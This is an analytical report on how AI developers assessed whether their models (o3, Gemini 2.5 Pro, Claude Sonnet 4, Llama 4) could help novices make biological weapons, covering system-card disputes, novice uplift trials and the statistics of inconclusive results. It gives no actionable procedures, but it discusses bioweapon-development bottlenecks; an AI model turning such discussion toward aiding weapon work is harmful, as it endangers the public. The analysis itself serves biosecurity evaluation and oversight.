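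On open-ended ProtocolQA, every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the consensus, and all but one scored below the median expert. The exception, o3 with web access and no safety training, beat the median by about one question out of 108 and would have needed about 12 more correct answers to reach the consensus.

Stein-Perlman could fairly say that this version is the one that matters, since it comes closest to showing everything the model can do. On that basis, o3 roughly matched a typical expert but not the experts' combined answers. The baseline is also uncertain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), a study of OpenAI's open-weight models, gives the same 54% as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, so OpenAI's two labels for the figure go back at least to 2025.

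His main objection still holds after the correction. The ProtocolQA result was the best evidence that o3 still had an important weakness, and OpenAI could have argued that a model which misses more than half of the "egregious" errors in common protocols would make a poor coach. Instead, it printed the scores and the conclusion without explaining how one led to the other. A reader could reasonably infer that ProtocolQA had kept o3 below High, or that the decision depended on something outside the card.

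Mowshowitz read the same card more favourably in one respect. He took the "on the cusp" passage as a very clear warning that risk was rising, and credited OpenAI with publishing the card on time. This is fair, because anyone who read past the headline rating would have learned that OpenAI expected to cross the threshold soon. He criticised the process, however. OpenAI had published its revised framework only two days before it released o3. Mowshowitz did not think the company had changed the rules to fit the model, but noted that he could not have told if it had. He also objected that OpenAI tested each model separately, although a user could give each part of a task to whichever model was best at it.

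OpenAI now also publishes these cards as web pages. The biology section of the o3 page has the same wording and figures as the 2025 PDF, so OpenAI has not revised its conclusion. OpenAI has added a section about the model's chain of thought, dated April 2026. The page's publication date of March 2024 must be a mistake, since o3 came out more than a year later.

The web copy of the deep research card has a more confusing error. It introduces a table of risks, such as prompt injection, and OpenAI's measures against them, but shows a list of High and Critical thresholds instead. The PDF has the correct table. The thresholds match the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, two months after the card's date. Someone who read only the web version could easily think OpenAI had judged deep research by them.

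### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made at a White House meeting in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. When Google later published a card, Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called it "meager". He told Fortune that the missing safety results suggested Google had released its most powerful model before it finished testing, but that Google might instead now be holding back results until a model was available to everyone.

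Google's statements fit the second explanation better. It was calling the model a "preview" at the time, and it wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. This explains the delay but does little to justify it, because people could already use the preview through Google's products, and any risk from the model began when they got access.

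Google based its reassurance on what it called a qualitative assessment. The AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT, records that Google found capability was growing across its models. Gemini 2.5 Pro could provide detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. But Google said no Gemini model "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages".

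This has the same weakness as the experts' opinion about deep research. Google's threshold was whether the model could "significantly assist" an actor with few resources. A model that got such a group past a bottleneck on one attempt in three would not be enabling progress consistently or completely, but the group might well find the assistance significant. Google may have had good evidence that its models fell far short of this, but its wording doesn't show that, because it would also be true of a quite helpful model.

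Google withheld most of what a reader would need to judge its conclusion. Stein-Perlman noted that it mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. He could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if stronger. Security is a good reason not to publish a list of the bottlenecks in making a weapon, but it doesn't justify withholding human scores on tests such as LAB-Bench, and FutureHouse had already published some of those scores.

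### Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 together with Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 protections only to Opus 4. It stated that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern for ASL-3 bioweapons-related capabilities". Anthropic published more biological results than Google did and gave thresholds for many of them. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic mostly failed to explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. He thought two of the thresholds, including the one for Anthropic's trial with human participants, were absurdly high.

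Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is relevant but doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 was safe. If Opus 4 scored 80 on some test and Sonnet 4 scored 70, Sonnet 4 would be safe if the danger began at 75 but not if it began at 65. Anthropic had not established where the danger began, since it had protected Opus 4 only as a precaution.

Stein-Perlman's most specific complaint concerned LAB-Bench. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it stated that the models had saturated its LAB-Bench evaluation and that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". The Claude 4 card reported the test again and noted that the new models were below the threshold, but did not mention that Anthropic had already stopped trusting the test to rule out risk.

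If LAB-Bench could no longer rule out danger from Sonnet 3.7, a score under the threshold could hardly rule it out for the newer Sonnet 4. Anthropic might have changed the test, or included the result only for completeness and relied on other evidence. Either would be acceptable, but readers would have to know which. Those without the earlier card would probably count LAB-Bench as further evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe.

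One reader who responded to Stein-Perlman defended Anthropic's high thresholds as a correction for tests that overstate how useful a model would be. The reader argued that current tests require little long-term memory or learning, so a model could do very well on them and still be of limited use in a real project. The reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. The argument would also apply to Opus 4, which took the same kind of tests, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently.

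### Llama 4

According to Stein-Perlman, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but did not share the results. Amazon reported a little testing of its Nova models, also without results. Stein-Perlman believed that other developers had run no such tests.

The amount of criticism is therefore a poor guide to which company was most careless. Righetti noted that he could criticise OpenAI in detail only because it had published scores, descriptions of its tests and the number of questions, and that other companies published much less. No one could write a similar analysis of Llama 4. Meta's statement may have been true, but Meta gave outsiders no evidence for it.

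### Did the tests show everything the models could do?

Righetti and Stein-Perlman also argued that the reported scores were probably too low, because companies put less effort into elicitation than users eventually would. Stein-Perlman's best examples come from tests of AI research. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after recalculating to give the model several attempts. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from an older Claude model, while METR, an independent evaluator, got 0.51 from the same model.

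These are large differences, but they don't show that the biology scores were too low by a similar amount. In a long programming task, a model can fail because it lacks a tool or stops too early. It has fewer ways to go wrong on a multiple-choice question, and OpenAI had already combined 32 attempts at each question for o1-preview. The argument is more persuasive for the long-form and open-ended tests.

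Righetti suggested that developers could allow for future improvements by forecasting them. Anthropic had done this for Claude 3. The model did not reach the warning level on any of Anthropic's hardest tests for biological and similar weapons, but the company estimated a 30% chance that it would do so on at least one test within three months as people found better ways to use it. OpenAI published no such estimate for o1-preview.

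### How the developers responded

None of the developers appears to have published a point-by-point reply to Righetti or Stein-Perlman. In later cards, OpenAI addressed some of Righetti's objections, though not necessarily because of him. By February 2025 it had replaced multiple-choice ProtocolQA with the open-ended version, which had its own expert baseline. It had also added expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test and dropped Cloning Scenarios from its list of biological evaluations. By August it had introduced TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures.

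All of these changes improved the evidence, but Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy for them. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required part of that explanation, by calling for indicative thresholds. The o3 card, the first OpenAI published under that framework, gives human baselines for three of its four biological tests but no indicative threshold for any of them.

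## Can a model outscore experts and still give a novice little help?

A model can outscore experts on a written test and still give a novice little help in a laboratory. The largest laboratory trial so far suggests that this was roughly true, in the summer of 2025, of several of the models whose system cards critics had disputed. Novices who could use the models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices who had only the internet. However, nearly everyone in both groups failed, and the models seem to have helped people get further before failing. The models also gave a lot of bad advice, though later models appear to do so less often.

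### The case for discounting test scores

OpenAI summarised the developers' defence when it justified its rating of o1-preview, saying that models can't replace hands-on skills. A fuller defence is that test questions contain relevant details an expert has already picked out, while a novice whose cells have died may know only that they died. If the novice asks a vague question and the model lists six plausible causes, an expert might dismiss four at once, but the novice has to guess. An expert also has a better chance of noticing when the model is wrong.

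A model can outscore experts and still be unreliable. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on VCT but got more than half the questions wrong. VCT's strict marking makes its error rate look worse than it is, but laboratory work can be just as strict, since one wrong ingredient can ruin an otherwise correct procedure.

Even perfect advice can only remove the obstacles that advice addresses. Suppose half of all novices would choose the right procedure and one in ten of those could carry it out, so that 5% succeed. A model that made every choice correctly would raise that to 10%, but further knowledge would not raise it more, because the remaining novices lack the manual skill to carry out the procedure. Novices also need a laboratory, equipment and materials, which a chatbot does not supply.

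*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the same argument about the whole route to an attack. Information is only one part of it, because an attacker must also physically make and release a biological agent. The paper concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. It also acknowledged that researchers had no detailed theory or evidence of how better information changes the odds of an attack, so the size of the effect is unknown and may not be small.

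This defence is serious because the thresholds for novices concern what a person could do with a model's help, so a good experiment with people should count for more than any test score. Most of the evidence comes from two studies from February 2026, one of which tested novices at a desk and the other in a laboratory.

### Novices at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examined whether novices could make use of what models know. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing for AI developers. They gave novices computer-based problems from eight collections, including VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. All the novices could use the internet, but only some could also use models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

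Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience attempted the longer coding tasks. Most did a single task, either with or without models.

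Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. They estimated that models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a very large gain.

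Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while virologists scored 22.2%. On SecureBio's pathogen test, models raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. These results may overstate how well novices did relative to experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

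The novices usually did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as high as the novices using them. Refusals don't seem to explain the difference, since nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The novices often didn't know when to trust the models. Most tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

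The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people add something on less structured problems, but the evidence is weak because a few participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online.

Novices also did no better with models on a long virology design task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models had less to contribute because every participant had been given the main published paper on the subject. If so, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right information. The result is hard to rely on, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models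 sometimes refused to help.

The study gives strong evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from models, but it doesn't show how much of those answers they understood. The answers they gave with a model's help were longer and often seemed to contain model-written text. Someone can copy a correct answer without being able to act on it, so the next question is what happens when novices have to do the work themselves.

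### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that addressed this question at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Luca Righetti, a senior author, had argued in 2024 that OpenAI could not tell whether o1-preview was dangerous in a novice's hands. Writing for METR (2026), he explained that nobody yet knew how far the models' strong test results carried over to novices doing laboratory work. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

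The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences, so they fit OpenAI's definition of a novice fairly well. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, which cover three of the releases critics had disputed. Filters for dangerous content were off.

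Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked through five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no protocols or technical help, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

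Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose their main measure, the number of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

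On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference. But Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, and only nine people did. With so few successes, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Other results point towards some benefit. The group with models grew their cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the end of the DNA-assembly task. Getting further without finishing could matter outside a trial, because a person with more than eight weeks might eventually complete the work.

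After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical analysis and estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is above 1 even though the group with models had fewer finishers, because the difference between four finishers and five carries very little information and the analysis draws on the individual tasks, most of which the model group did better on. The estimate therefore depends on the tasks being similar enough for success at one to be informative about another. It also covers separate tasks, and nobody in the trial had to combine them into one continuous project.

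The other public laboratory evidence comes from much smaller studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to genetically engineer harmless bacteria. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet. OpenAI supplied the models, having earlier announced a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos in the o1 card.

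Los Alamos National Laboratory says the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills. The pilot can show how people use a model at the bench, which was part of its purpose, but not how much the model helps. If each group had five people, and four succeeded with the model and one without it, chance could still easily explain the difference. The participants also interacted, so one person's success may have depended on someone else's.

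### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. The desk study ended with a written answer, but in the laboratory, novices who had a correct written answer still had to find the materials, keep everything sterile and recognise whether their cells looked healthy.

A model also had less to add in the laboratory because the internet was more helpful there than on VCT, which deliberately covers things that people can't look up. Among novices with only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

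Hong and colleagues also found that the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. The group with models made its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but was about as likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, the other senior author, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

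A more accurate model won't help novices much if they fail because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from lab practice, but it could if they fail because the model told them to use the wrong materials. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. They concluded that tacit knowledge was probably not the only barrier, which complicates the developers' defence.

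That is good evidence that the trial's result will become outdated, but it isn't evidence that novices would succeed today, because correct advice would have removed only one of the reasons they failed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A developer that cites the trial to defend a current model therefore has to explain why the improvement in advice would make no difference.

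How people used the models may also have mattered. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. Better prompting might have helped, but people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit, or more conversation may not help someone who can't tell good advice from bad. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

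### How much depends on tacit knowledge?

The developers' defence draws on an older argument that people can learn to make biological weapons only through practice, usually alongside someone who already has the skill. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that, on the strictest definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words. On that definition, a model can never supply tacit knowledge, but it can reduce how much knowledge is tacit by putting more of it into words.

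Ho and Berg distinguish "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing, from other tacit knowledge. VCT tests only know-how that experts don't usually write down but can describe when asked. A high score is therefore evidence that one kind of tacit barrier has weakened, but it isn't evidence about physical skill. Ho and Berg also doubt that physical skill deserves as much emphasis as sceptics give it, because expert virologists treat it as one obstacle among several.

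Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the strongest attack on the tacit-knowledge argument in their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely on it too heavily and may create a false sense of security. They divide technical work into elements of success, such as obtaining materials, carrying out procedures and dealing with unexpected problems, and argue that a model can describe each element in words. They also object that the usual tests overlook how much models could help people who already have some skill.

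Their evidence includes the case of an extremist with no formal scientific training who taught himself a series of difficult chemical procedures, largely from online sources. They consider those procedures more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn demanding practical work without a teacher.

This case doesn't show how often such people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose it knowing that someone had. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living cells, which can fail for reasons that are hard to see. The man also succeeded without AI. If the internet alone was enough for him, his case is evidence that the barrier was already lower than many assumed, but not that a model lowers it further.

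They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and found that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance. This undermines any claim that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence about uplift, because Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, not what a novice managed to do with it. In the trial a year later, novices asked newer models for help with related tasks and often received wrong answers. People who know a subject well may ask better questions, and they can recognise a good answer.

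The trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the novices without models managed it anyway. But so many participants struggled at first to measure small volumes of liquid accurately that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day so people could move on. Tacit knowledge seems to be a real barrier for some skills and a modest one for others, so neither side can settle the argument with a general claim about laboratory work.

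Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that the developers' evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They attributed this largely to how little the evaluations could show, and they could not rule the danger out. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that studies with people would provide the strongest evidence, but argues that tests are still useful as weaker evidence. This is reasonable, provided developers don't treat the lack of stronger evidence as reassuring.

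### Facilities, materials and long chains of steps

Some sceptics would remain unconvinced even if models could teach every laboratory skill. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that AI helps with research and planning, but points out that most of the later steps are physical and that all of them have to succeed. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%, and helping with a few steps still leaves it very low.

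The arithmetic is right, but the effect of a model's help depends on how it is spread across the steps. If a model made one step certain and left the other six alone, the chance of success would only double, from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it raised every step from 50% to 70%, the chance would be about 8%, ten times the original. That per-step improvement is roughly what Hong and colleagues estimated per task, although their estimate was very uncertain and covered only laboratory tasks. A long chain of steps keeps a novice's absolute chance of success low, but it can also turn a modest improvement at each step into a large relative increase in that chance.

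Olvera's calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. Someone who could try each step up to three times, with the same chance of success each time, would complete all seven about 39% of the time. They would need enough time and materials, and they would have to recognise when a step had failed. Recognising failure is one of the things novices find hardest, and the troubleshooting tests are meant to measure it.

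Access to facilities is a separate obstacle. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely address this, and the trial left it out because Active Site provided the laboratory and everything in it. However, many people already have access to such facilities through their work or studies. Li and colleagues added in 2024 that physical obstacles may weaken as laboratories automate and outsource more of their work, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. These points don't show how far the physical obstacles have already weakened.

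Even a much larger trial would not settle how much a model helps a novice. Ho and Berg noted that a laboratory study can overestimate the danger by using tasks that are too simple or by supplying facilities that an attacker would have to find. It can also underestimate the danger, since an attacker may have more time and much stronger motivation than a paid volunteer. The Active Site trial had all of these features. Its results are best taken as evidence about laboratory skills in mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against using them as a worst-case estimate.

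The defence also applies only to novices. Hong and colleagues suggested that trained scientists benefit more from models because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, but their trial included no such group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI's argument that helping experts carries limited risk doesn't hold for a biologist moving into an unfamiliar speciality. Such a biologist already has experimental skill and often a laboratory, and mainly lacks the specialist knowledge that models are best at supplying.

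## When does an inconclusive trial justify saying there is no meaningful uplift?

An inconclusive trial justifies saying there is no meaningful uplift only if its results rule out every uplift large enough to matter. Most trials of AI and biological weapons have been too small to do that. Two studies from early 2024 reached reassuring conclusions anyway, and critics objected to both.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "small"

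Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the model had no effect. A high p-value therefore means that chance could easily explain the result. But a small trial will often give a high p-value even when the model helps a lot, because chance alone can produce large differences between small groups.

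*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned doctors about confusing the two. One of its examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their results were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

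A trial's power is its chance of giving a significant result if there is a real effect of a particular size. The bleeding trial had only 5% power to detect the difference its researchers considered worthwhile, so it was almost certain not to give a significant result, whether or not one treatment was better.

A series of inconclusive trials isn't necessarily reassuring either. Altman and Bland described 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but all 24 trials together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

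A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of effects that are compatible with the results. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. A credible interval comes from an analysis that starts with assumptions about how large the effect might be and updates them with the data. If those assumptions are sound, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies inside a 95% credible interval.

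To claim that an effect is too small to matter, researchers also need an equivalence margin, the smallest effect that would matter. For uplift, the whole interval must lie below the margin. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success rate. The table shows what the developer could conclude from four invented trials.

| Success rate with the model, relative to without | 95% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
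|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.4 | No | No meaningful uplift |
| 1.1 times | 0.4 to 3.0 | No | Too uncertain to say |
| 1.4 times | 1.1 to 1.8 | Yes | Some uplift, but too little to matter |
| 3.0 times | 1.5 to 6.0 | Yes | Uplift that may be large enough to matter |

The first two trials have the same estimate and neither is significant, but only the first supports the conclusion that there is no meaningful uplift. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could pick one just above the top of whatever interval it got.

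### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of the experts and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well, so it was comparing groups of 25. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating and using a biological weapon. Graders scored the accuracy of the answers out of ten without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

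GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant by OpenAI's test. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and added that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive.

"At most" implies an upper limit, but 0.88 points is only the best estimate of the experts' gain, and the true gain could be larger. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. If the footnote refers to the experts, and OpenAI used the one-sided test it describes, the top of the 95% confidence interval for their gain is no higher than about 1.9 points. Whether a gain of 1.9 points out of ten is still "mild" depends on what the extra accuracy would let someone do, which OpenAI said it was uncertain about. It also said that the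 study could detect only very large effects.

The students' result is even less reassuring than it looks. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but the students used the standard version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. Their gain of 0.25 points therefore doesn't measure how much an unrestricted model would have helped them. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so the study is weak evidence about novices.

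The main statistical dispute was about the Bonferroni correction. If researchers run 20 tests of things that have no effect, they should expect about one to come out significant at the 5% level by chance. The correction reduces the risk of such false positives by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value has to be below 0.5% to count as significant. But the correction also makes researchers more likely to miss real effects.

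Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction, because it suits researchers who test many things without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably made an honest mistake that understated the risk.

Marcus is right about total accuracy. A correction that reduces false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss is a poor choice for a safety test. OpenAI seems to have known this, since it wrote in the same article that missing a real risk could be much worse than raising a false alarm, and that researchers should choose their statistical methods accordingly. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to Marcus.

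Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only one time in 32 if each task were a coin flip. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the group with GPT-4 happened to include slightly better experts, it would tend to lead on every one.

Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least eight out of ten, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 17% of the time. He also chose this task after seeing the results for all five, which makes a striking difference easier to find.

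The scoring may also have hidden some of GPT-4's benefit. As Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even if those were correct. OpenAI reasoned that an early failure would prevent the later steps from working. This rule is sensible for judging whether a plan would succeed, but someone who used GPT-4 to get everything right except the first step could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

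### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND Corporation, January 2024) describes an exercise in which researchers played attackers. Twelve teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning an attack in one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models from 2023. Experts in biology and security then rated the plans on a nine-point scale for how likely they were to work.

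The plans from teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. Mouton and colleagues accurately reported that they had found no statistically significant difference. They also concluded that the models could not help with planning a biological attack. According to Walsh, RAND went further when it announced the results, saying that such models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be overstated, because the study tested only planning.

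The teams' published scores imply a 95% interval for the models' effect, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Teams without a model averaged 3.5, so even a gain of 0.8 would have raised the average only to 4.3. On RAND's scale, a plan that scores 4 has multiple flaws, and a plan needs a 7 to count as satisfactory. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these models could not turn a typical team's plan into a workable one, but it doesn't show that they made no difference.

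Even the narrower conclusion applies only to models with their safeguards in place. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. This is useful evidence about that product, but much weaker evidence of what the model could have done without safeguards.

The teams also differed too much for such a small study to isolate the effect of a model. The eight teams with a model scored between 1.98 and 5.11. RAND later added a team that was highly experienced with AI models, and it scored 5.24, the highest score. However, fewer experts judged its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success on the biology to its careful reading of scientific papers, and concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether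 it had a model.

They also acknowledged that inexperienced participants or the study's design could have produced the same null result even if the models were dangerous. They recommended involving more researchers and making the teams more alike.

### What nine successes can show

The 2026 laboratory trial was much larger, but only nine of its novices completed the core sequence of tasks, four with models and five without. Hong and colleagues reported three estimates of how much the models changed the success rate:

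| Estimate | Success rate with models, relative to without | 95% interval | Rules out a doubling? | Rules out a tripling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the nine successes | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) | No | Yes |
| Core sequence, using data from all five tasks | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | No | Yes |
| A typical task of this kind | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) | No | Yes |

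The interval for a typical task runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial would therefore support a claim of "no meaningful uplift" on such tasks if the developer had decided beforehand that only a tripling of the success rate would matter, but not if it had decided that a doubling would. A rough calculation from the same interval gives a probability of about 13% that models at least double the success rate and about 1% that they at least triple it.

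However, the evidence against a tripling is fragile if it rests only on the number of people who finished. If one more person with a model had completed the core sequence, each group would have had five successes, and the same statistical method would have given an upper limit of about 3.1. The trial could not then have ruled out a tripling. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success.

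Hong and colleagues designed the trial to find out whether models help, so they set no equivalence margin. They expected models to slightly more than double the success rate, and all three intervals include an effect of that size. They nevertheless wrote in their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex procedures. This fairly describes what happened in the trial, but as a claim about what the models can do, it holds only if doubling the success rate isn't a substantial increase.

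Showing that there is no meaningful uplift would take a much larger trial. Suppose 6.6% of people finish with or without the model, the same share as in the trial's internet-only group. A trial would then need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, and about 1,350 to have the same chance of ruling out a 50% increase. Making the tasks easier or giving people longer could cost less than recruiting so many. If about 30% of participants could finish, 76 people in each group would be enough to rule out a doubling.

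The conclusion can also change if a developer measures uplift in percentage points instead of as a ratio. The nine successes rule out a gain of more than about seven points. A developer with a margin of ten points could therefore truthfully report that the trial found no meaningful uplift. But a model that doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would also be within that margin, because the gain is only 6.6 points.

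Ratios have the opposite problem when many people succeed without a model. On the trial's cell-growing task, 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded. Even if everyone with a model had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high, so a developer looking for a doubling on this task could not have found one.

### Who decides what is "meaningful"?

The developers decide when an inconclusive trial justifies saying there is no meaningful uplift. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it didn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and asked for more research. In its GPT-4 study, it treated a score of eight out of ten as a sign of increased concern. Marcus called this cut-off arbitrary because nobody knew how the scores related to success in the real world.

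Marcus also argued that even a tiny effect could matter, since one successful attack could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to set a low margin, but if it is too low, no practical trial could show that a model's effect falls below it. At the laboratory trial's success rate, ruling out a 10% increase would require more than 24,000 people in each group. A developer with a margin that low would need other evidence, such as a model's clear failure on a much easier test.

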